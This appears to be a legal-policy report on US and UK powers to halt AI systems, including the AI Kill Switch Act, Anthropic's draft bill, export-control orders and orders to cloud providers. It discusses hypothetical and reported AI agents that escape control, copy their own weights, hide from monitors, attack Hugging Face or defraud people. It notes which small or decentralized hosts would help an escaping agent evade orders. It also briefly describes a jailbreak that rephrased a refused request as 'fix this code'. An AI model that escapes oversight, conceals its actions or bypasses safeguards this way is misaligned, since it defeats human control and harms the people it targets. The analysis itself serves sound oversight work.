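US Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. According to Perez, it is the first American proposal that would let a public authority halt a running AI system. The Secretary of Homeland Security would hold this power and exercise it through the director of CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency.

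The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, sets two monetary thresholds. A "covered technology" is an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A "covered entity" must operate such a technology, or a system that incorporates it, and offer it to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar. Together with its affiliates, it must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts anyone who offers a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. The Secretary must update both definitions by rule within 90 days and every year after that, so the thresholds could change.

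Within the same 90 days, the Secretary would have to require covered entities to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary would also have to consider a graduated scheme with milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability, or moving customers to an earlier version.

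An emergency order depends on a "covered incident". There are four kinds, and all of them must happen outside structured testing:

- somebody or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
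- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only one of the four requires any harm. The sponsors' press release, Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), describes an order against a system "that can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill itself does not limit the order to such systems.

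A company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, which is slow for an emergency power. OpenAI shut down the last model version involved in the July incident nine days after recognizing the agents as its own, so a company in that position could finish the clean-up before its report was due. The Secretary could act before receiving the report, but would need some other way to learn of the incident.

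The Secretary can issue the order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and deciding that an incident has occurred. The order can require any action proportionate to the incident, including the four just listed. The company must preserve the model weights and its usage data, warn affected users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. CISA must then verify compliance, by audit or inspection if necessary, and the Secretary must report to Congress.

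The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company also has 60 days from receiving the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. to review it. The bill sets no deadline for the court and no expiry date for the order.

Violating the act would cost up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day. A model that only just meets the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day, so defying an order could cost nearly fifteen times the model's revenue. A company with any money to lose would therefore comply before contesting the order.

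### Whether an order could reach an escaped copy

Suppose a covered company's model gains unauthorized access to its own weights and copies itself to someone else's server. The bill lists such access as an example of loss of control, so this would be a covered incident if it happened outside testing. The Secretary could send the company an order the same day.

It is much less clear what the company would do with the order. Unlike SB 1047, the Kill Switch Act does not limit the shutdown duty to models the developer controls. The duty applies to the covered technology "of such covered entity", which could mean every copy wherever it runs, but a company can't stop a program on a machine it can't access. It could close any of its own accounts that a copy still used. It would also have to preserve the weights, which could help investigators recognize other copies. The order "may include" four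 listed actions, so the Secretary could probably demand others, such as help searching for copies. A company that tried and failed would have a decent defence, since good faith and culpability both affect the size of the penalty.

An order to the compute provider hosting the system would be more useful, but the bill mostly doesn't allow one. The customer operates whatever runs on a rented machine, and the provider's rental income would not normally count as revenue from the model. Perez also reads the bill as directing orders to the entity that operates the technology, not to compute providers. The Attorney General could sue over a violation of the act, but a provider with no duties under the act could not violate it.

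The text may still cover a stray copy hosted by a large cloud company, because these companies also sell access to leading models. If one of them earned $500 million that way from the model that escaped, it would be a covered entity for that model, and the Secretary could argue that its duty to be able to stop the model extends to a stray copy on machines it rents out. That argument would not work against a small hosting firm or the private owners in a decentralized market, so an escaping agent would have reason to choose those hosts.

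The bill would require the Secretary to update the definition of a covered entity, weighing the burden on small businesses, national-security capabilities, how developers release their weights, and anything else that seems relevant. That last factor gives the Secretary broad discretion. But a court might well refuse to let a department extend the definition to hosts in general, because Congress would have written it to cover operating and selling AI models, not renting out computers.

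The bill would have no effect on the example agent. The person who launched it is gone and never earned $500 million. Its hosting providers do not operate the model, and the developer of the open-weight model has no access to the agent's copy.

The bill would also have been an awkward fit for the July attack on Hugging Face, although Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out that the agents came out of an internal test and that the attack used a model OpenAI had not released. The government could argue that a test stops being a test once the agents leave the controlled environment, but it would have a harder time showing that an unreleased model had earned $500 million the year before. The bill's date helps explain the mismatch. Its text is dated 13 July, when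 the agents were still attacking Hugging Face and nobody outside the two companies knew about it.

### Prospects in Congress, and a British proposal

In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress in January. If that fails, the bill lapses and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lieu would then be in a stronger position, because House Democrats will control the chamber and have elected him chair of their caucus, their fourth-ranking post. But Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

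The United Kingdom had no binding AI statute as of July 2026. A proposed UK amendment covered shutting down both data centres and AI systems, but the government rejected the idea in September. A power over data centres would avoid the main gap in the Kill Switch Act, because an order could go directly to the host. But it would be imprecise if it closed a whole site to stop one agent.

### Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act

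Politico published another proposal on 16 October 2026, a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would let the government block the release or use of a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or "the model evading its developer's controls", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Outside evaluators would assess the companies and report any such risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing.

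Commerce could not then order anything itself and would have to petition a federal court. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). The judge would also have to weigh the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, objected that the draft does not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model alone.

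The draft's damage threshold is ten times that of the Kill Switch Act, and it involves a judge before the order is issued rather than after. It is more useful in one respect, because it would let the government act on an imminent risk, whereas the Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to find first that an incident has occurred. In practice this difference is smaller than it looks, because the Kill Switch Act counts concealment and disobedience as incidents even when nobody has been harmed.

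The draft is relevant to ownerless agents mainly because it mentions models that evade their developers' controls, which describes an escaped model fairly well. But a single escaped agent would rarely pose an imminent risk of a billion dollars in damage. The case would also concern the model as a whole, and the developer would be the opposing party even if it had no control over the escaped copy.

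The draft would also override some state laws, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Hashim adds that its wording would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. States have been more active than Congress. Florida, for example, is trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Calvin thought the draft would probably make it harder for a court to restrict the development of the most advanced models.

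Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered some of this. He called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He also said the draft left out ideas the company was still working on, such as how to slow the pace of development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was not satisfied, arguing that a company that circulates a bill shows Congress what it would accept and that the terms were too weak even as a compromise.

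The main rival to Anthropic's draft is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July. Both rely on outside evaluators, but the FRONTIER Act would require them to meet standards and hold a licence, while Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. The lawyer Charlie Bullock expects that self-certified evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. This matters for shutdowns because a court that must decide for itself whether a risk is imminent will depend on what the evaluators write. Hashim does think Anthropic's draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on failures to contain a model.

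The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing new risk disclosure, audit and incident reporting requirements on AI developers. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revision that would keep more protective state laws, but Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that no new text had followed. Lieu has said he would reject a federal standard that prevents states from setting stricter rules.

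### Arguments for and against a shutdown power

The 340 incidents in Perez's study where an available stop went unused are good evidence for a shutdown power. Companies lose money when they switch off a product, and they also tend to be the first to know that something is wrong. An official with power to compel them would change their incentives, and the existence of that power alone might make them act sooner. The duty to keep a working shutdown capability is also useful, because an operator who is willing to stop an agent may discover too late that it can't do so reliably.

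Another argument for such laws comes from how officials act without them. The government disclosed no specific national-security finding for its June export-control order to Anthropic. Anthropic contested the order but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A dedicated statute can set a threshold, require reasons and provide an appeal, all of which an improvised order may lack.

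Critics worry first about security. A control that can switch off a system used by millions of people would attract attackers, who could use it to cut off hospitals and banks that depend on the system. The Kill Switch Act reduces this danger by leaving the controls with each company instead of creating a central government switch. An attacker could still forge an order. The bill contains no procedure for verifying orders, and a penalty of $20 million a day gives companies a reason to obey quickly. Perez recommends that companies authenticate every stop command and confirm that the sender is authorized to order that kind of intervention. The agent should have no part in these checks and no way to disable them.

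A genuine shutdown order can also do damage. The bill requires the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the general rules, but an emergency order need only be proportionate to the incident. This looks like a drafting gap that would be easy to close.

Political misuse is harder to deal with. The Secretary, a political appointee, would decide that an incident had occurred, order the shutdown, and then rule on the company's objection. An administration that disliked a company could keep its main product offline for weeks before a court ruled. The report to Congress and the appeals court's review are real checks, but both come after the damage. Anthropic's draft would require a judge's approval first, and Hashim describes it as self-protection by a company that a capricious executive branch had targeted. That requirement would make abuse much harder, but the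 government would have to build a detailed case while the system kept running. An order that took effect at once and lapsed after a few days unless a judge confirmed it would stop a system almost as quickly as the Secretary's order and leave much less room for abuse, but neither text provides for one.

The triggers in the Kill Switch Act are also very broad. If a customer-service model promises refunds against its operator's instructions because it has learned that refunds please customers, it is arguably pursuing a goal that the operator did not intend, and the bill would allow the Secretary to declare a loss of control. The trigger for concealing an "intention" is even vaguer, because researchers have no agreed way to establish what a model intends.

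A defender of the bill would answer that a narrow trigger comes too late, because by the time ten people have died, an agent that hides from its monitors may have copied itself to machines nobody knows about. This is a good reason to let officials act on early signs, but a much weaker reason to let them shut down a whole model on the same evidence. The bill's only check on such a shutdown is the word "proportionate". Congress could limit the Secretary to the milder measures the bill already lists, such as suspending one account or disabling one capability, until there is evidence of serious harm or of a copy running outside the company's control.

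## Emergency and national-security orders to cloud and compute providers

No AI-specific law that Perez surveyed covers compute providers, so a US official who wanted to halt an ownerless agent through its host would have to use older powers, of which four matter most. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the President can block dealings in which foreigners have an interest. Under the Defense Production Act, the President can direct private industry for national defence. The Commerce Department can require companies to get a licence before exporting technology, and it can ban information technology from foreign adversaries.

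| Power | What must be true first | Who must obey | Speed | Court review | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEPA | A declared emergency with a foreign source, and a foreign interest in the property | Anyone under US jurisdiction | Same day, if an emergency is already in force | A lawsuit afterwards, with deference on national security | Officials may be unable to show that an unknown owner is foreign |
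| Defense Production Act, Title I | The order promotes the national defence | US businesses | Days to weeks | A lawsuit afterwards | Congress built it to direct supply, not to stop anything |
| Supply-chain rules | Technology from a foreign adversary that poses an undue risk | The parties to the transaction | Months | A lawsuit after the final decision | Useless if the technology has no link to an adversary |
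| Export-control letter | A risk that the technology will serve a listed military or weapons purpose | The company that receives the letter | Immediate | Very narrow, because Congress ruled out most ordinary challenges | A company that rents out machines may not be exporting anything |

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the statute behind most US economic sanctions. To use it, the President must declare a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024, *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*). The President can then investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions under US jurisdiction in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The President might not need a new declaration to act against an AI agent that hacks or defrauds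 people, because presidents have kept renewing a 2015 declaration about malicious cyber activity from abroad.

An order under IEEPA could work quickly against a customer nobody can name. The Treasury Department already publishes the cryptocurrency addresses of people under sanctions, and US companies must then refuse payments from those addresses. It could list an AI agent's wallet in the same way, and a cloud company could check its billing records for the address. IEEPA also protects a cloud company that complies in good faith from a customer's lawsuit. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that sanctions on Russia already cover some "cloud-based services".

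IEEPA's requirement of a foreign interest is a serious obstacle. If a programmer in Ohio set up the example agent and died, no foreigner owns any part of its account with the US cloud company, so IEEPA does not apply to that account. The agent's contracts with private owners in three other countries do involve foreigners, but those hosts are the least likely to comply with a US order. Officials who suspect a foreign owner can block property while they investigate, but they would eventually need some evidence, such as foreign logins. It is also unclear whether software that nobody owns is property, the central question in the dispute over sanctions on Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency-mixing service.

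IEEPA also exempts personal communications and "informational materials". In 2020 the Commerce Department tried to bar US companies from hosting the video app TikTok and distributing it to new users, and two federal judges blocked the restrictions largely because of these exemptions. The host or readers of an agent that mostly writes posts and sells text would have a similar defence, but it would be much weaker if the agent steals passwords. Bullock and colleagues consider it unsettled whether the exemptions protect a transfer of model weights.

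The Supreme Court narrowed IEEPA in February 2026, holding 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that it does not authorize tariffs. The government had relied on the President's power to "regulate" imports, and the majority refused to read a power to tax into that word. An order to stop serving a customer has a stronger legal basis, because the statute explicitly lets the President "prevent or prohibit" transactions. But three of the six justices also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which judges look for clear words from Congress before accepting a claim to sweeping economic power. That doctrine would probably be a problem for a permanent system for policing AI on every US cloud that relied on IEEPA alone, but hardly for an order covering a few servers.

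### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to make sure the military got what it needed. Title I lets the government put its contracts ahead of a company's other orders and "allocate materials, services, and facilities". The government used its power to prioritize contracts during the COVID-19 pandemic to get masks and ventilators made on its timetable. According to Bullock and colleagues, no administration has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War.

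Neither power authorizes the government to stop a customer's program, but officials might be able to do so indirectly. They could place a priority order for the specific machines an agent is renting, which would force the cloud company to move the agent off them. The order would have to name those machines, because the company could otherwise fill it with spare ones. The agent could still rent different machines an hour later. To prevent that, officials would have to forbid the company to take the agent back, and a judge would ask how such a ban related to supplying the national defence.

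Dodge (2024), in *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act*, writes that to use Title I the President must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government can't meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The statute attaches these findings to controls on the general distribution of a material, so an order for eight chips might not need them. Still, they show what Congress had in mind. Dodge proposes using the act to buy chips for a public cloud, which fits the act far better than shutting down a tenant on a private cloud.

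Bullock and colleagues consider whether the government could use the Defense Production Act to allocate chips only to companies that meet safety conditions, or to tell the others to prioritize different work. They call this unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely. When President Biden used the act to demand safety reports from AI developers, critics complained that it is "about production... not restriction". Bullock and colleagues reply that safety testing is part of making a sophisticated product. That is a good defense of demanding information, but it does little to justify ordering a company to cut off a paying customer.

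Sections 705 and 708 of the act would help more. Section 705 lets the President demand information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", which could force hosts to reveal which accounts were paid for from a given wallet. Section 708 lets companies make voluntary agreements, with the President's approval, and gives them a defence against antitrust suits. Bullock and colleagues suggest it as a way for AI laboratories to cooperate on safety. Cloud companies could use it to agree in advance to share an agent's identifiers and refuse it service together, which they might otherwise hesitate to do as competitors. The 2019 renewal of the act ran only to September 2025, so any plan that relies on it depends on Congress continuing to extend it.

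### Supply-chain rules

Executive Order 13873, issued in 2019, lets the Commerce Department prohibit transactions in information technology from companies that a foreign adversary owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. Harvard Law Review's essay calls the order a poor fit for the Anthropic case because its purpose was to control imports. The order fits some ownerless agents better. If an agent runs on its own copy of Kimi, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, Commerce could argue that a US cloud company is helping somebody use software from a company under Chinese jurisdiction, and could prohibit that use.

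Such a ban would be slow and very broad. Under the normal procedure, Commerce makes an initial finding, gives the parties 30 days to respond, and then decides. When it banned the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky in June 2024, its first ban of this kind, it allowed updates to continue for about 100 days so that customers could switch. Commerce would also have to choose between banning the model for every US user, most of whom are harmless, and trying to write a ban around one customer it can't identify. Neither option would cover an agent running on an American open-weight model.

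In February 2026, the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. That label concerns what the military and its contractors may buy. It is unrelated to these rules and didn't turn off any model.

### How an export-control letter works

Export controls can take effect faster than any of these. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can use an "is informed" letter to notify a company privately that a particular transaction now needs a licence, without first publishing a rule or inviting comments. In August 2022, BIS used such a letter to require Nvidia to get a licence before selling certain AI chips to China and Russia, effective immediately.

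These letters normally concern specific buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes them as fairly routine for semiconductor sales to China, and often a first step towards public restrictions. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that the State, Defense and Energy departments must sign off on licence applications but not on these letters, S&P Global (2026) reported.

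### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the public, had safeguards that blocked most cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners, for finding and fixing weaknesses in their own systems. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to CEPA (2026), a think tank, Fable refused to review some code for security flaws but did the work when the researchers asked it to "fix this code". In one case it also wrote code that showed how to exploit a flaw.

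At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before sending either model out of the United States, moving it between or within foreign countries, or releasing it to a foreign person on US soil, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The requirement would last until BIS sent another letter. Gizmodo reported that Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties".

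The order still allowed Americans to use both models, but Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both from everyone within hours. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected that the government was recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow bypass, and that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases by leading AI companies.

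The two sides gave conflicting accounts of what happened before the letter. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described a jailbreak (a way of bypassing a model's safeguards) that could help make a working cyber weapon. He said the government had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic denied that anyone had genuinely sought its cooperation or given it technical details. The published evidence on the severity of the bypass favours Anthropic, but the government has not published its own assessment. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit, including much weaker ones, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

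Lutnick's letter instead cited the risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would get hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). On 18 June, four members of Congress, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), asked for the evidence behind that finding and the conditions for ending the restriction. They also asked whether Commerce had skipped a consultation process that the statute requires.

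On 26 June the government let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Access returned worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and it blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the classifier also flags more harmless coding requests. The company promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity.

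The letter that ended the restrictions reserved the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the letter set no criteria for reimposing them and offered no hearing or appeal. The firm is not neutral, since it represented Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that sued the government on 23 June, but the June letters support its criticism. Customers who had built products on Fable 5 had no part in the negotiations and received no warning.

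### The disputed legal basis

The order's legality depends on whether an AI company "exports" a model when a foreigner types a question and gets an answer. Commerce relied on two provisions. One lets it require licences where there is an unacceptable risk of use by the military intelligence services of listed countries. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the second provision before.

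*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control. The weights are the clearest case because they are the technology itself, but users of a hosted model never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff. Particular answers might also count as controlled technology if they contained information necessary for, say, a cyberattack tool. Use of the running model itself is the most doubtful case, since export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of US software. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law fell short.

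Rozenshtein nonetheless found the order's legal framework plausible on its face. Harvard Law Review's essay is more sceptical. BIS explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology does not count as releasing it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The government's best reply is that heavy use can gradually extract a model's capabilities through distillation, in which someone asks the model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The essay responds that the rule on sharing technology with foreigners inside the United States excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though experts can sometimes reconstruct the original source code from it. It is hard to see why the mere possibility of distillation should be treated more strictly.

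The order was also far broader than its stated reason. A risk from military intelligence in a few countries doesn't obviously justify a ban on a Canadian hospital or a French engineer living in California. No court ruled on these issues. Legion dropped its suit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Future challengers would also have limited grounds to sue, because the 2018 act excludes export-control decisions from the usual judicial review of agency action. They could mainly claim that an official violated the Constitution or exceeded the statute.

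### What the case means for an ownerless agent

The June order shows that the US government can get a leading AI model switched off worldwide within hours, on contested facts and an untested legal theory. The order worked because Anthropic has staff and assets in the United States and had far more to lose from prosecution than from 18 days without two products. It also ended access to Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, where copies ran on those companies' machines.

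Almost none of that carries over to an agent that runs its own copy of an open-weight model. Nobody would receive the letter or fear the penalties. The export rules generally exempt software published without restrictions, and that exemption would probably cover an open-weight model. If BIS wrote to the cloud company instead, the company could reply that it had exported nothing, since it had rented a machine to a customer in the United States, or at least to one whom nobody had shown to be foreign.

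One export rule does suit hosts. Americans and American companies need a licence to "support" certain foreign weapons programmes and military intelligence services, which includes providing any contract or service they know may assist them. BIS can state by letter that a particular activity falls under this rule. If an ownerless agent were stealing secrets for a hostile intelligence service, BIS could tell its US host that it needed a licence to keep renting machines to the agent, and then refuse one. The host would have to shut the agent off, and nobody would need to decide what counts as exporting a model. The rule would not cover the example agent, which defrauds ordinary people for rent money.

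The June order also had the side effect of barring Anthropic's foreign employees from the models. This would be dangerous in a real loss of control because, as Rozenshtein notes, those employees could include the researchers needed to fix the problem. Officials who want a company to find escaped copies should let its engineers work on them.

### What a provider may do without an order

Cloud companies don't have to wait for a government order, because their standard contracts let them suspend customers who break the law, endanger others or fail to pay. Amazon Web Services' customer agreement, for example, lets the company suspend a customer immediately upon notice if the customer's use poses a security risk to the service or to any third party. An ownerless agent that attacks other computers from a rented machine clearly poses such a risk, and one that defrauds people violates the usual ban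 on illegal activity. The provider doesn't have to prove that the customer is a program or that its owner has vanished.

An order to the cloud provider is probably the fastest lawful way to stop an agent on a US cloud. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that compute providers enforce AI regulation, including by disabling uncontrollable systems that behave like computer worms. According to the paper, a provider can probably tell from billing and hardware data roughly what kind of work a customer is doing and how much computing power it uses, but can't check the details without looking at the customer's code and data. The proposals focus on very large customers, so an agent on eight rented chips would attract no attention until somebody complained.

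The law on technical self-help, in which a private party disables a system without first going to court, depends mostly on who owns the machine. A provider may turn off its own hardware, subject to its contract. If it is wrong about the customer, it may owe damages, though cloud contracts usually cap them. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted in some form, a company that leases out business equipment, such as a physical server, may disable it after the customer defaults, as long as this doesn't breach the peace. A private owner who rents out a computer through a decentralized market can unplug it and lose the fee.

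The Stored Communications Act generally bars a provider from voluntarily giving the government the contents of customers' communications. Exceptions include disclosures to protect the provider's own property and disclosures in emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. An agent that commits fraud will rarely create such an emergency, so investigators would normally need a warrant for the contents. A provider that suspects an agent should therefore copy the machine's memory and disk before shutting it down, because the shutdown could destroy the evidence.

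A host that removes an AI agent from its own servers has no right to break into other computers to pursue the agent's copies. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization, and it has no exception for victims who retaliate. Members of Congress proposed one in 2017 and again in 2019, but neither bill passed. In July 2026, Hugging Face was therefore free to remove OpenAI's agents from its own servers, but it could not lawfully have broken into the machines they came from.

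Providers also have little incentive to act, because a customer that pays on time and causes trouble only for others still brings in income, and investigating it costs money. A firm that specializes in renting out computing power anonymously for cryptocurrency has even less reason to investigate. Legal orders matter most for providers that could stop an agent but would prefer not to.

### Proposals for a power over infrastructure

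Perez proposes a statute that would let the agency overseeing an AI system give emergency orders to the companies that supply its infrastructure. These include compute providers, services that host models, and the gateways that carry an agent's requests to its tools. The agency could order them to interrupt specified activity when this is necessary to avert "serious, imminent harm". Each order would:

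- identify the activity to be stopped and limit disruption to other users;
- state the reasons for it;
- expire after a short period unless the agency shows again that it is necessary;
- specify the conditions for restarting the system and who may certify that they are met;
- be open to prompt review by the people it affects.

This would fix most of what went wrong in June 2026. Anthropic received no technical explanation, the restriction had no end date, and the government improvised the conditions for lifting it. The proposal also would not require a foreign connection or a claim that a host is exporting something. Compared with the AI Kill Switch Act, it would let officials act before an incident is complete and direct orders to a party they can still find when they can't find the operator.

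Perez includes several kinds of companies because an agent can survive if only one of them halts it. If the company that hosts the model cuts it off, the program that directs the agent keeps running and may switch to another model. If the host of that program shuts it down, somebody can start it again elsewhere, and orders or payments it has already sent will still go through. Stopping an agent may therefore require several companies to act together, and Perez wants all of them to agree on an interruption plan before anyone deploys the agent.

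The plan requirement is the part least suited to ownerless agents. A bank that deploys an agent can arrange a plan with its suppliers, but a person who wants to launch an agent and disappear has no reason to make one. It is also unclear which agency is "the agency charged with oversight of the system" when no agency has been told that the system exists. A workable statute would have to name one agency to deal with unclaimed systems and let it act without a plan, using technical identifiers such as machine addresses, wallet addresses and a digital fingerprint of the model weights.

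The requirement of serious and imminent harm would probably exclude the example agent, whose fraud brings in a few hundred dollars a day. Congress could reasonably leave such cases to the police and to providers' own rules. A harder case is an agent that has done little damage so far but copies itself to new machines each day. If officials wait until serious harm is imminent, there may be too many copies to stop, so a statute should probably make uncontrolled copying a separate ground for an order.

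Any American statute would still not cover private chip owners in other countries, so the example agent could keep running on their hardware, though more slowly. Heim and colleagues stress that their proposals need other countries to take part, because AI work would otherwise move to places with less oversight.

### Constitutional limits

An order to shut off an AI agent could violate the First Amendment if its real target is what the agent publishes. In the 1990s, judges held that export rules on publishing encryption software were an unconstitutional restraint on speech. Bullock and colleagues think the argument for restricting model weights is stronger, since weights control what a computer does and people can't read them. The agent's readers and host have their own rights, so no court needs to decide whether the agent has a right to speak. The government can't avoid the problem by informally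 pressuring the host, because the Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. An order that describes conduct, such as breaking into computers or taking money by deception, is much less likely to violate the First Amendment than one that describes opinions or topics.

The Fifth Amendment requires due process before the government takes someone's property, but not always a hearing beforehand. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a federal law that let inspectors halt dangerous surface mining immediately, because mine owners could get a prompt hearing afterwards. Perez's proposal follows the same pattern. Officials must still give their reasons. A federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury violated due process when it froze an Oregon charity's assets without adequate notice of its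 reasons, and that it should have obtained a warrant. An ownerless agent can't claim these rights, but the host can, and so can an owner who turns up later. A short expiry date and a published notice would protect both with little added burden.

The Constitution also limits what the President can do without Congress. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled against him because no statute gave him that power. A president who ordered cloud companies to cut off an agent with no foreign connection would be in a similar position, because IEEPA would not apply and the Defense Production Act would have to be read very broadly. The June 2026 executive order on AI would not help, since an executive order can't create a power that Congress has not granted, and this one explicitly disclaims mandatory licensing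 of AI models. Most large providers would probably obey anyway, as Anthropic did. But a provider that refused would have a strong case, and the agent could keep running while the courts heard the case.

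## Shutting off networks, power and chips

Every order described so far must name a company, an account, a wallet or a machine. Investigators will not always be able to do that. They may know that an agent is attacking hospitals and that its traffic comes from three large data centres, but not which of the thousands of customers there is running it. They can still cut off something the agent shares with other customers, such as the network, electricity or chips. Harmless customers would lose service too, so the law generally requires a much more serious emergency.

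### Closing networks in the United States

The main American power over networks comes from section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. 606), titled "War powers of President". The President can close a radio station only after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a "state of public peril or disaster" or another national emergency. The President can close a "facility or station for wire communication" only after proclaiming a state or threat of war involving the United States. In both cases, the President must also consider the closure necessary for national security or defence.

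These triggers are poorly suited to stopping an ownerless agent. In an emergency short of war, a President could switch off the public's mobile phones, which depend on radio, but would have no clear power over the cables that connect data centres and carry the agent's traffic. War also normally requires an enemy. Officials could call the agent's attacks a threat of war if they suspected that a hostile state had launched it, but they would be guessing.

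A court might not press the government on whether a situation counts as "war" under Section 706 of the Communications Act. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *How terminological ambiguities in Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934* explains that the statute does not define the word and that the few relevant rulings are old and very deferential. In 1919 the Supreme Court refused to examine President Wilson's reasons for taking over the telephone system.

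Lawyers also disagree about whether section 706 covers the internet. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), argued in Brookings' *Could Donald Trump claim a national security threat* that it does. The act's definition of wire communication supports him, since it includes signals sent by "wire, cable, or other like connection" and the related facilities. Jessica Rosenworcel, then an FCC commissioner, noted in 2020 that nobody had applied the section directly to the internet. According to Next TV's *Rosenworcel Warns of Potential Presidential Ability to Shut Down the Internet*, she thought a President would need only a favourable opinion from the Attorney General to do so.

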